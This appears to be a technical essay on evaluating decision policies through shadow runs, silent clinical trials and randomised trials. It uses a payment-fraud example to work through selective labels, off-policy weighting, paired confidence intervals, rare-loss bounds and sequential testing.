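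Wu describes a new automated observer for an AI agent system in daily use. It checked the system's output for internal errors that the system had turned into plausible text. In shadow mode it reported suspected errors without lowering quality scores or alerting anyone. On its first production run it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources repeated for good reason, a false alarm that would have recurred every day. Wu corrected the rule the same day, and the observer then raised no alarms in 26 days of shadow running.

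Before the observer could go live, every systematic false alarm had to be fixed, and it had to cost almost nothing to run on quiet days. It also needed either a confirmed detection or a period without alarms. It qualified with a period without alarms, so it went live without having caught a real failure in production.

Preparations for the switch revealed two faults that had gone unnoticed for 26 quiet days. The program that launched the observer never loaded the setting that would make it live, so the observer would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. Automated tests had also been writing invented failures into the production records for about two months. A third fault was found on the first live day. The observer's alarms were reported as affecting quality scores, but they had no effect because the software prepared the scoring request before adding them. A company can test for such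 faults by feeding in a few clearly labelled artificial cases and checking that each produces the right action and log entry.

Over 12 recorded days of live use, the observer again raised no alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was therefore undefined, and Wu's plan did not allow the quiet period to be described as a success. This restraint was justified because, in an offline test, the observer's fixed rules had caught all six known failures but none of four new kinds. The lack of alarms could therefore mean either that nothing went wrong or that the observer missed the failures. Wu fixed the rules for analysing the live period only on 31 July, five days after it began, though reportedly before reading its data. The evidence also comes from a single system, described by the person who built and runs it.

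### Silent trials in medicine

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, say a silent trial can test more than accuracy, including whether an AI system fits into a hospital's daily workflow and where to set the cutoffs between risk categories. They consider silent trials underused. Most silent trials resemble shadow runs that keep the existing process live, since clinicians carry on as before.

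A review of silent trials from around the world, led by Lana Tikhomirov and published in *Nature Health*, found large differences in how researchers conduct the trials and what they measure. No formal guidelines exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials focused on measures of little clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The reviewers would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

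In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development, only some of them silent trials. They found that strong results on past data often didn't persist in new settings. A model studied by Kwong and colleagues deteriorated markedly in its first silent trial. Another, studied by Schinkel and colleagues, remained stable even as clinical conditions changed, with its output hidden from clinicians. Eighteen varied studies are too few to estimate how often a model will perform worse in a silent trial than it did on past data.

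Two further trials found smaller declines. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month trial in 2025 of a system that reads clinical notes for harmful immune reactions. The system processed 884 notes and did worse than it had on past records, which the researchers attribute to changes in the mix of cases and in how staff wrote their notes. Its output matched human review on the cause of the reaction in 87% of notes, but on severity in only 62%. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this difference, which matters if a hospital is considering automating one judgment and leaving the other to people.

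*From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. In a silent test covering 5,882 appointments over 13 months, the model's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen missed appointment than to a randomly chosen kept one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers attributed part of the fall to changes in the appointments. Prostate scans, for example, rose from 2–3% of appointments in the training data to 5% during the test.

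A test doesn't always need to be this long. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the length needed depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. A hospital learns within days whether a patient kept an appointment, but it has to wait six months to check a prediction of death within six months.

The hospital can't determine from either AUROC figure whether it should act on the model's predictions. If staff phone everyone above some risk level, the model's value depends on how many missed appointments the calls prevent, what an empty scanner costs, and how long the calls take. The payment company would have the same problem if its shadow run produced only an AUROC for p. Policies A and B have the same AUROC because they use the same p, but their costs differ by $5,380.

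## Finding out which decision was right

Policy A and the analyst disagree on about 385 of the 1,000 payments that policy B escalates. The saving of $5,380 depends on which decision was right for each of those payments, but the log of a shadow run records only the decisions.

### Treating the reviewer as the truth

Assuming that the analyst is always right is a common and large mistake in scoring the log. It is the quickest method because her decisions are already there and nobody has to wait for a cardholder to dispute a payment.

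Of the 600 escalated payments that A would approve, the analyst blocks about 51. If her decision counts as the truth, all 51 become frauds that A missed, at $200 each. Of the 400 payments that A would block, she approves about 333, and these become honest customers whom A would have turned away, at $20 each. A's errors then appear to cost $16,915, when they really cost $11,900. (Dollar figures in this section use exact averages, so they can differ slightly from the rounded counts.)

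| | Scored against true outcomes | Scored against the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A's errors on the escalated payments | $11,900 | $16,915 |
| The reviewer's errors | $2,520 | $0 |
| Review cost | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Saving from escalation | $5,380 | $12,915 |
| Break-even review cost | $9.38 | $16.92 |

The whole exaggeration of $7,535 comes from about 34 payments on which A was right and the analyst was wrong. About 29 of them are legitimate payments that she blocked. Each one loses the company $20, but the scoring records a gain of $200. The other five or six are frauds that she let through, each a loss of $200 recorded as a gain of $20. In both cases the scoring overstates the value of escalation by $220 per payment.

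A break-even cost of $16.92 should raise suspicion, because a review by this analyst can't be worth more than $15.45. But a company that uses her own decisions to score her will also record α and β as zero. This raises the calculated maximum to $18.18, so $16.92 no longer looks too high.

The method also gives reviewers credit for bad decisions. Suppose an analyst ignored the evidence and blocked 30% of the escalated payments at random. She would disagree with A more often, so escalation would appear to save $37,600 when it would actually cost $8,820 more than full automation.

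Medical studies run the same risk when they report agreement with clinicians. In the trial of a system that looks for harmful immune reactions, the 87% and 62% were rates of agreement with human review, and the system may have been right in some of the mismatches. Further analysis of the same records rarely shows which was right. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* says that label biases cannot be observed from observational data alone, and that investigating them almost always requires domain experts. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends documenting how labels were generated and flagging those left to one person's discretion as at high risk of bias. The payment company could add a column to its log for the source of each outcome, such as a cardholder's dispute or an analyst's opinion.

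### Outcomes that a block hides

If an analyst blocks a payment, no money moves and no cardholder has anything to dispute, so even with better records the company never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues describe the same difficulty with bail in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. Outcomes seen only after one of the possible decisions are called *selective labels*, and the cases that have them are not a random sample.

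D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company could use repayment records to check whether the AI system was right to reject loans that human loan officers had approved, but it had no such records for loans that the officers had rejected and the system would have approved.

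The size of the gap at the payment company therefore depends on which policy is live. In each case, the company can calculate the lowest and highest possible saving by assuming the worst and then the best about every hidden payment.

| Live policy | Disagreements with visible outcomes | Disagreements with hidden outcomes | Possible saving from escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 333 that the analyst approved | 51 that the analyst blocked | $430 to $11,705 |
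| A | 51 that A approved | 333 that A blocked | −$66,725 to $6,590 |

With B live, the 333 visible disagreements are worth $5,455 before the cost of review. If all 51 hidden payments were frauds, the analyst prevented another $10,250 of losses. If all 51 were legitimate, she cost the company $1,025. After subtracting $4,000 for the reviews, escalation is worth between $430 and $11,705. Even the lower figure is positive, so the company can conclude without investigating any blocked payments that escalation pays for itself.

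With A live, the range is too wide to be useful, because up to 333 hidden payments might each have been a $200 fraud. This is a stronger reason to run B live than the lower workload is.

The lower end of the range happens to be above zero. If a review cost more than $4.43, the range would include losses, and the company would have to find out more about the 51 hidden payments.

### Waiting for outcomes and filling gaps

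Waiting is often enough to find out whether a payment that went through was fraudulent. In his conference talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat explains that a cardholder may take a week or two months to notice a fraudulent charge, so Stripe, an online payments company, left a 60-day gap between the payments it used to validate a model and the present.

Waiting is reliable only if victims report fraud. Suppose half of the frauds that the analyst approved and A would have blocked never lead to a dispute. The company would count them as legitimate and overstate the saving by about $600.

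Honest customers also give the company information about blocked payments when they complain. If 80% of them do, as in the earlier estimate of G, the company can confirm that about 23 of the 51 hidden payments were legitimate. This lowers the upper end of the range from $11,705 to $6,645. The lower end doesn't change, since it already assumes that every hidden payment was legitimate. The company should check each complaint, because fraudsters can complain too, and it shouldn't assume that a payment was fraudulent just because nobody complained.

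Another option is to estimate the missing outcomes from the visible ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lists this among the heuristics researchers often use, along with substitute outcomes that are easier to observe. In the example, the analyst approves about 549 of the 600 payments that A would approve, and 0.5% of the 549 are fraudulent. If the company assumes the same rate among the 51 she blocked, the saving appears to be about $480. The true rate among the 51 is 44%, because she blocked them for good reasons that aren't in the log, such as a suspicious phone call.

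Filling the gap in this way assumes that the reviewer knows nothing beyond what the log records. The resulting error is in the opposite direction from that of scoring against her decisions, which assumed that she is never wrong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which a single estimate is possible. Cases with the same recorded data must have the same chance of a bad outcome whether or not anyone observes it, and every type of case must have some chance of having its outcome observed. When the decision-maker acts on unrecorded information, the paper gives only a range, and only for certain ways of weighting errors.

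Even complete records may not be enough. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even if the decision-maker has no private information. For example, if analysts block every payment from a certain kind of shop, the company has no outcomes from those shops to weight more heavily.

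Differences in leniency between reviewers can make up for some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, starts with the cases approved by the most lenient reviewer, since these provide the most outcomes. It then removes the cases that an algorithm rates riskiest and counts the bad outcomes among the rest. The method requires cases to be assigned to reviewers as if at random, and it can't test an algorithm that approves more cases than the most lenient reviewer does.

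### Asking other experts

The company can also show the hidden payments to a panel of other analysts. The panelists shouldn't know what A or the first analyst decided, and they should also see some payments on which the two agreed, so that they can't guess why they were given a payment. Three opinions on each of the 51 payments would cost about $600, at $4 per opinion.

If the panel members have the same error rates as the first analyst and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote misses 2.8% of frauds and wrongly labels 0.7% of legitimate payments as fraud. But people with the same training looking at the same screen tend to make the same mistakes. If the panel repeated the first analyst's mistake on half of the 29 legitimate payments she blocked, the company would overstate the saving by about $3,200.

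A panel's unanimity is therefore hard to interpret. In the payment example, all the analysts might block orders shipped to a particular neighbourhood, either because they know of a fraud ring there or because they distrust the people who live there. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' consistent decisions to fill in missing outcomes when there is reason to think the consistency comes from expertise. When it may come from a shared prejudice, they suggest using the filled-in outcomes only to test whether a model trained on the visible outcomes is reliable.

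New evidence helps more than extra opinions do. By the time the panel meets, the company may know whether the cardholder disputed other charges from the same week, or whether the card was later reported stolen. The first analyst did not have this information, so a panel that uses it is less likely to repeat her mistakes.

### Letting some blocked payments through

The most reliable way to find out whether blocked payments were fraudulent is to let a random few go through. In his talk, Manapat illustrates this with made-up figures. A system scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. Stripe lets 5% of those through, which is 5,000 payments, and 4,000 of them turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20, so the 100,000 must include about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through. The system therefore catches about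 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

The weight of 20 is one divided by the 5% chance of release. A fraud with this chance is counted 20 times if it is released and not at all otherwise, so on average it is counted once. The same reasoning works when release chances differ, as long as each payment's weight is one divided by its own chance, so a payment with a 1% chance of release has a weight of 100.

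The general version estimates what any new policy would cost from records of another:

V = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] cᵢ

Here n is the number of cases, xᵢ is the information the system has about case i, aᵢ is the action taken and cᵢ is the resulting cost. The live policy took that action with probability π₀, and the new policy would take it with probability π. *Breaking Determinism* (2025), which uses rewards in place of costs, gives the condition for an unbiased estimate: the live policy must have had some chance of taking any action that the new policy might take. If the company never releases payments above some value of p, no weighting can show what would have happened if it had.

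If the payment company runs B live and releases 10% of the 118 payments that the analyst blocks, it lets through on average about seven frauds that she had caught, at a cost of $1,440. It also lets through about five legitimate payments, which saves $92.

The company can get the same information about the saving for much less by releasing only payments that A would have approved. There are 51 of these among the 118 blocked payments. A and the analyst agree on the other 67, so their outcomes don't affect the comparison. Releasing 10% of the 51 costs about $450 in fraud. If the company spent the full $1,440, it could release 32% of them and estimate the saving more precisely.

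Manapat spreads the cost in a similar way, by lowering the chance of release as the score rises. When a payment gets the highest possible score, the model rates fraud as almost certain, so releasing the payment costs a lot and reveals little. He suggests treating the losses as a budget, such as $10,000 a month in fraud that is deliberately let through, and spending most of it near the cutoff.

The draw should happen after the analyst decides, and she shouldn't know which payments go through, or she may become careless about them. The software must also record each payment's chance of release at the time of the draw. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a similar method for choosing artwork. A small share of viewers see images picked at random from a known distribution, so the probabilities are "known by construction" and nobody has to estimate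 them afterwards.

Weighting makes estimates from small samples volatile. With a 10% chance of release, only about five of the 51 payments go through, and one fraud more or less among them changes the estimated saving by $2,200. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) compares weighted estimates with live A/B tests run over a year at a large payments company. The policies adjusted payment requests to make banks more likely to authorise them. The weekly correlation between the estimates and the live results stayed above 0.8, but it took about a million transactions for most of the variance to disappear.

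Egg also tried predicting outcomes with a model fitted to past data. The predictions were negatively correlated with the live results, even though Adyen had a very large amount of data. This is one company's experience with one model, but it suggests caution about using predictions to fill in missing outcomes. Adyen uses the weighted estimates to choose which policies to test live, not as a replacement for live tests.

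Deliberate release harms people. If each fraud costs an unreimbursed customer $300, seven released frauds cost customers about $2,200. The company should repay them because it knowingly took the risk. In a hospital or a court, random release may be indefensible whatever the financial cost.

### When no later fact settles the matter

Sometimes nobody can observe the outcome that would show which decision was right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery. For some patients, the treatment decision itself makes it impossible to see whether they would have recovered. The researchers evaluate models separately on patients whose outcome is certain and on the rest, for whom they use experts' guesses about what would have happened, which they describe as imperfect but clinically meaningful.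 Separate evaluation lets readers see how much a conclusion depends on expert opinion.

In other tasks, experts disagree about what counts as a right answer. *Artificial or intelligent?*, a paper on choosing medical students with machine learning, says that perhaps the greatest challenge is finding a suitable outcome to train on. There is no consensus on what makes a good doctor, so even waiting 20 years to see how each student turned out wouldn't show who should have been chosen. Researchers often use supervisors' ratings instead, which again treats one person's judgment as the truth.

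Suppose the payment company also forbids payments to misleading investment schemes. Its analysts review 1,000 such payments at $4 each and block 100 that the system would have approved. A strict expert thinks 70 of the 100 blocks were right, and a lenient one thinks 20 were. With F = $200 and G = $20, escalation saves $9,400 by the strict standard and loses $1,600 by the lenient one.

Averaging the two opinions would give a saving of $3,900, but this is a poor summary because the experts are applying different standards, not making noisy measurements of the same quantity. The managers have to decide which standard to enforce. If a review cost only $2, escalation would save money under either standard, and the managers could choose a policy without resolving the dispute.

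Once the company has a standard, it can ask a committee to judge a sample of cases by that standard, then compare both policies' decisions with the committee's. It should send some cases to the committee twice. If the committee contradicts itself on 10% of them, a policy that disagrees with it on 10% may be making no mistakes. Even official answers need checking, since some of those in the fact-checking study were wrong or ambiguous.

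### A randomised trial in court

Random assignment can sometimes measure the difference between two ways of deciding even when one of the possible decisions hides the outcome. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used it this way in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrested person's first hearing, the judge can release them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the person's risk from age and criminal record, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge only in a randomly chosen half.

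They judge a decision by what the person would do if released on a signature bond. In the main analysis, a false negative is a signature bond followed by a new crime, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed one. The combined loss is

R = (share of false negatives) + ℓ × (share of false positives)

where ℓ is the cost of a false positive relative to that of a false negative. For the payment company, ℓ would be G/F, or 0.1.

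The researchers can count false negatives, because those people were released, but they can't count false positives. They therefore can't calculate R for the judge with or without the recommendation, but they can calculate the difference between the two. Suppose each half has 1,000 people. In the first half, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who commit no new crime, and in the second, to 620. The halves are alike on average, so about the same number of people in each would commit no crime if released. If that number is 700, the judge makes 100 false positives in the first half and 80 in the second. If it is 750, the judge makes 150 and 130. Either way, the judge makes 20 fewer in the second half.

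The same method can't give an exact figure for the PSA deciding alone, because it never did. The October 2024 version of the paper, in which Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse the same 1,891 cases, includes these counts:

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 | 162 |
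| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Replacing the judge with the PSA would change nothing when both favour the same decision. When only the PSA recommends cash bail, the judge releases the person on a signature bond, so what they do can be observed. But it is unknown what the 89 people in the first column whom the PSA would have released and the judge did not would have done if released. The PSA would have added 89 false negatives if all of them would have committed a crime, and avoided 89 false positives if none would have.

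D'Amour shows that with a single live policy, the gap between the best and worst cases for the difference in R is (1 + ℓ) times the share of such people. Here they are 9.4% of the column, so the gap is about 19 percentage points when ℓ = 1. The payment company's range works the same way, with each of its 51 hidden payments adding F + G = $220 to the width. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by combining both halves of the trial. The halves are alike on average, so each gives a minimum number of people of each type, and the researchers can use the higher minimum.

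Showing the judge the PSA's recommendation increased agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but had little effect on accuracy, and none of the differences in error rates was statistically significant. The paper's claim that the PSA alone does worse than the judge rests mainly on the PSA being harsher. It would have produced substantially more false positives, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

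Whether that harshness matters depends on ℓ. The researchers tested values from 0.01 to 100 and found the judge alone preferable to the PSA alone when ℓ was at least 1.78, meaning that unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that, the data didn't favour either, so they wouldn't settle the choice at the payment company's ratio of 0.1.

The researchers also had Llama 3, an open language model, decide from the same inputs as the PSA. It too was harsher than the judge, in every group of defendants they examined. Llama 3 is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would decide. The best rule they found for choosing when to show the judge the PSA lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

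These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial. In a summary of the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) give the rate of new crime as 28% with the PSA available and 27% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They offer two explanations as their best guesses. The PSA may not have separated high-risk people from low-risk people well, and bail itself may have done little, since they estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

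If so, many of the decisions that Ben-Michael and colleagues count as correct prevented nothing. Their measure depends only on what a person would do on a signature bond, and they acknowledge that the right decision may also depend on what the person would do under cash bail. The payment company has less of this problem, because blocking a fraudulent payment stops it.

### What carries over to a shadow run

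Ben-Michael and colleagues' results require that the outcome depend only on the decision, not on how it was made. A shadow policy's decisions can't affect customers in any other way because they stay in the log, but a live reviewer's work can. If the analyst phones a customer before approving a payment, a thief may get scared and stop using the stolen card. The company would then see less fraud on that card than if A had approved the payment immediately.

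One case must also not influence the decision on another. The researchers used only first arrests to make this more plausible. In a shadow run, the software meets this condition if the company carries out none of the shadow policy's actions. But analysts learn from earlier payments and may hurry when the queue is long.

A shadow run can compare A with the analyst even though it doesn't assign cases to policies at random. As D'Amour notes, software can decide any past case again, so A's decision is available for every payment. A person can't decide the same case afresh both with and without help, so to find out whether analysts do better when they see p, the company would have to show it for a random half of the escalated payments, as in Dane County.

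With B live and A in shadow, the company is therefore in the same position as the researchers were with the PSA alone. It can calculate a range for the saving and narrow it with complaints, panels or random releases.

A randomised split between A and B avoids the problem because both policies are live. If each handles 5,000 payments, B approves about 150 more legitimate payments than A and lets through eight or nine fewer frauds. These differences are worth $4,690, or $2,690 after paying for 500 reviews. The company can calculate these figures without knowing the outcome of any blocked payment, but the comparison is noisier.

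## How much evidence a shadow run gives

Policy B saved $5,380 on one batch of 10,000 payments. The next batch will contain different frauds, and the analyst will make different mistakes, so the saving will differ. The company needs to know how far its one result could be from the long-run average. Suppose for now that the company has verified every outcome that affects the comparison.

### The difference on each payment

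For each payment, the company subtracts the cost under B from the cost under A:

dᵢ = (cost of payment i under A) − (cost of payment i under B)

The average of these differences, d̄, is the saving per payment, which is $5,380/10,000 = $0.54. With n payments, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is

d̄ ± 1.96 s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Here s is $10.96, so the interval runs from about $0.32 to $0.75. If the company repeated the run on many batches, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true average. This one lies wholly above zero, so the batch is good evidence that B costs less than A at current prices.

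The table shows where the uncertainty comes from. The counts are averages, so some are fractions.

| Payments | Number | Difference on each | Share of the sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not escalated | 9,000 | $0 | 0% |
| Escalated, A and the analyst agree | 615.5 | −$4 | 0.8% |
| Fraud that A approves and the analyst blocks | 22.5 | $196 | 71.8% |
| Fraud that A blocks and the analyst approves | 5.5 | −$204 | 19.0% |
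| Legitimate payment that A blocks and the analyst approves | 327.75 | $16 | 7.0% |
| Legitimate payment that A approves and the analyst blocks | 28.75 | −$24 | 1.4% |

A and the analyst disagree on about 28 frauds among the 10,000 payments, and these supply some 91% of the sum of squared differences. The number of frauds that she catches and A misses would typically vary by about five from one batch to the next, and five frauds are worth nearly $1,000. The company should therefore check these 28 outcomes especially carefully. When B is live, the company can't see most of them. If it released a random 10% of the blocked payments that A would have approved, the interval would widen to roughly ±$0.60.

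The formula also assumes that payments are independent. Thieves often use a stolen card several times, and an analyst who misses one of those payments may miss them all. If the 28 frauds came in groups of five, with the same result throughout each group, the interval would be about $0.54 ± $0.46, more than twice as wide. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, recommends a clustered standard error for questions that come in related groups. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) gets a similar correction by resampling whole groups instead of single rows. The payment company could group its log by card or by shop.

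### Why a random split needs more payments

If the company instead splits the 10,000 payments at random between A and B, it gets the same $0.54 on average, but the interval is ±$0.62. That range includes zero, so the company cannot tell which policy is cheaper. It would need about 84,000 payments to match the precision of the shadow run.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the advantage of paired comparisons with a standard formula:

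variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

In the example, the variance of the difference is 290 + 216 − 2 × 193 = 120. The covariance is large because A and B make the same expensive mistakes on the payments that B doesn't escalate. Splitting the payments between the policies loses this benefit and also doubles the variance, because each policy gets only half of them.

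The gain from pairing is usually smaller when the two systems have less in common. Wang's example is a coding test with 164 questions and two language models that each get about half of them right. Their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different if researchers treat them as separate samples, but by only about 8 points if researchers compare the models question by question. Also averaging several answers to each question lowers this to between 2 and 4 points, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. A company whose policy uses a language model could likewise run the policy several times on each payment in a shadow run and average the costs. It can't do this with an analyst, who will remember the payment.

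A company that has to run a split can recover much of the lost precision. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, points out that a case on which both policies choose the same action adds noise to an A/B test but no information about the difference. Jeunen weights each outcome by how much more likely one policy was than the other to choose the action taken, and proves that this never increases the variance of the estimate. Policies A and B have fixed rules, so payments on which they agree get a weight of zero. The company would compare only the 1,000 payments in the band, about 500 under each policy. This would shrink the interval from ±$0.62 to ±$0.32, so the split would need a little over twice as many payments as the shadow run instead of eight times as many.

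*Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) proposes a method that chooses which actions to try, sending more of the traffic to those on which the policies disagree. In simulations, the method estimated the difference between the policies more accurately than existing methods in every setting tested.

### McNemar's test counts errors, not costs

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, is a common way to compare two classifiers on the same cases. It uses only the cases that exactly one of the two gets right. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), Dietterich found it preferable to the usual test for a difference between two proportions.

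In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), for example, a new method is right and the old one wrong on 8 of 20 problems, and the reverse happens on one. If neither method were better, each of these nine problems would be equally likely to favour either. The probability of a result at least as lopsided as 8 to 1, in either direction, would then be 20/512, or about 4%, so the new method is probably better. The other 11 problems, on which both methods are right or both are wrong, don't enter the calculation.

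In the shadow run, the analyst is right and A is wrong on about 350 payments, and the reverse is true of about 34. McNemar's test would clearly show that escalation reduces errors. But the test doesn't include the cost of a review, and it counts a $20 error the same as a $200 one. Its result would be the same if a review cost $10, even though B would then cost $620 more than A.

Counting corrected and spoiled decisions can even favor the wrong option. Among the 600 payments that A would approve, the analyst corrects about 23 of A's decisions by catching frauds and spoils about 29 by blocking honest customers. By this count she does slightly worse than A, though the difference is well within what chance could produce. But the frauds she catches are worth $4,500 and the wrongful blocks cost $575, so after $2,400 for reviews she saves $1,525.

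The paired interval estimates the difference in cost directly. For these 600 payments, it runs from a loss of about $320 to a saving of about $3,370, so the evidence for reviewing them is weak. For the 400 payments that A would block, the saving is $3,855 ± $1,100, so the company can be much more confident about reviewing them. The single figure of $5,380 for both groups does not show this difference.

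### Losses too rare to appear in the log

Suppose a rare kind of fraud has F = $1,000,000, and the batch contained none. If such frauds got through at a rate of q per payment, the chance of seeing none in n payments would be (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urge surgeons to remember this "rule of three" when they read that an operation has had no complications.

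With n = 10,000, the limit is 3 in 10,000. At a loss of $1,000,000 per fraud, the run does not rule out an expected loss of up to $300 per payment, compared with a measured saving of $0.54. To lower that bound to $0.54, the company would need about 5.6 million payments without such a fraud.

Pairing doesn't help here. A rare fraud that both policies approve cancels out, so the comparison depends on frauds that A approves but an analyst would catch. These can occur only among the 600 escalated payments that A would approve. If none are found there, the rate in that group could still be as high as 3/600, which is again 3 in 10,000 across the whole batch.

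A loss as high as $300 is consistent with the run, but $300 is not an estimate of the loss. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against using the upper limit as the expected rate when making a decision. Their example is a newborn who was the first to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. They put the baby's chance of having the disorder at 5.3% with their best estimate of the test's false-positive rate, but at only 1.8% with the supposedly cautious rule-of-three limit.

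They recommend combining the clean record with what is already known. Suppose industry data suggest that one payment in a million is a $1,000,000 fraud, and the company gives this estimate the same weight as 100,000 payments of its own. Its expected loss is $1 per payment before the run and $0.91 after it. Both figures exceed the measured saving, and almost all the information comes from the industry data. If the company started with no information and considered every fraud rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, its estimate after the run would be $100 per payment.

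The company can reduce the possible loss more easily than it can measure the rate. If it capped each payment at $1,000, the loss it could not rule out would fall from $300 to $0.30 per payment without further testing.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The 95% guarantee holds only for one look at a sample size chosen in advance. It no longer holds if a manager keeps checking the saving and ends the run as soon as the interval excludes zero. If A and B cost the same and she checks after each tenth of the run, the chance that at least one check wrongly shows a difference is about 19%. More checks raise it further. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) calls ordinary intervals and p-values "wholly unreliable" when people monitor a test continuously and act on what they see.

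Sequential methods let the company check the results as often as it likes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) explains their usual building block, the e-process. It works like a gambler's money in a game that is fair or unfavourable if the two policies cost the same. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the costs differ. If they don't, the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20, however long the game lasts. The company can therefore check after every payment and stop as soon as the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the costs differ.

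Applying this test to every possible value of the saving gives a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Each interval is wider than it would be for a single planned look. With a common type of confidence sequence, tuned for 10,000 payments, the company's final interval would be about ±$0.33 instead of ±$0.21. If the saving built up at its average rate, the sequence would exclude zero after about 4,000 payments. The company would be wise to continue past that point, because the method relies on large samples and only about 11 of the influential frauds would have occurred.

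Molitor and colleagues also suggest stopping when the interval is narrow enough, whether or not it excludes zero, or only when it is both narrow enough and excludes zero. A required width suits the payment company because it prevents a run from ending on a few lucky catches. In their simulations of surveys in which people choose between profiles, often more than half the studies stopped early and the average number of participants fell by over 25%. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built these methods into its commercial experimentation service.

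Verified outcomes also cost money, so a sequential test can save on experts as well as time. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends Abraham Wald's 1945 test, which stops once the evidence favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough. The extended version also selects whether each item is judged by AI, a person, or AI followed by a person. The payment company might use it to test whether 20% or 40% of a group of blocked payments were fraudulent. In the paper's numerical example, the combination cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of AI alone and people alone. The method treats the person's answer as the truth, so a second analyst's opinion may not be good enough.

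### When old evidence has to support a current decision

These intervals describe payments like those in the log. Outcomes can take two months to arrive, and fraud may change in the meantime. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that no amount of past data can guarantee the current error rate without an assumption about how fast it changes.

The proof compares two worlds in which the company has the same past outcomes, current payments and scores. In the first, every payment that the system is about to approve is legitimate, and in the second, every one is fraudulent. The company can't yet tell the two apart, so it must make the same decision in both, and any error limit below 100% that it announces will be false in the second. The argument applies to every policy whose outcomes arrive late, including one that has passed a long shadow run.

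Deng's framework therefore requires the company to state in advance how fast the error rate might rise. An audit, in which a person finds the true outcome, covers a random share of all payments, including automated ones. The system may approve payments below some score only if

(upper limit from audits) + (allowed rise per period) × (average age of the audits) ≤ (maximum error rate)

Suppose the company tolerates 2% fraud among automatic approvals and assumes that the rate can rise by 0.1 percentage points a week. If its audits are eight weeks old on average, the rate could have risen by 0.8 points since then, so the audits have to show a rate below 1.2%. At 95% confidence for a single cutoff, that takes at least 249 audits without an error, compared with 149 if the rate could not rise. With a fraud limit of 0.1%, the company would need 2,995 error-free audits even if the rate could not rise,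 in line with the rule of three. Deng's own calculations require more evidence because they test many cutoffs repeatedly.

Deng tried the framework on three public datasets, auditing 10%, 20% and 30% of cases respectively. Cases that the system could not decide automatically went to a person.

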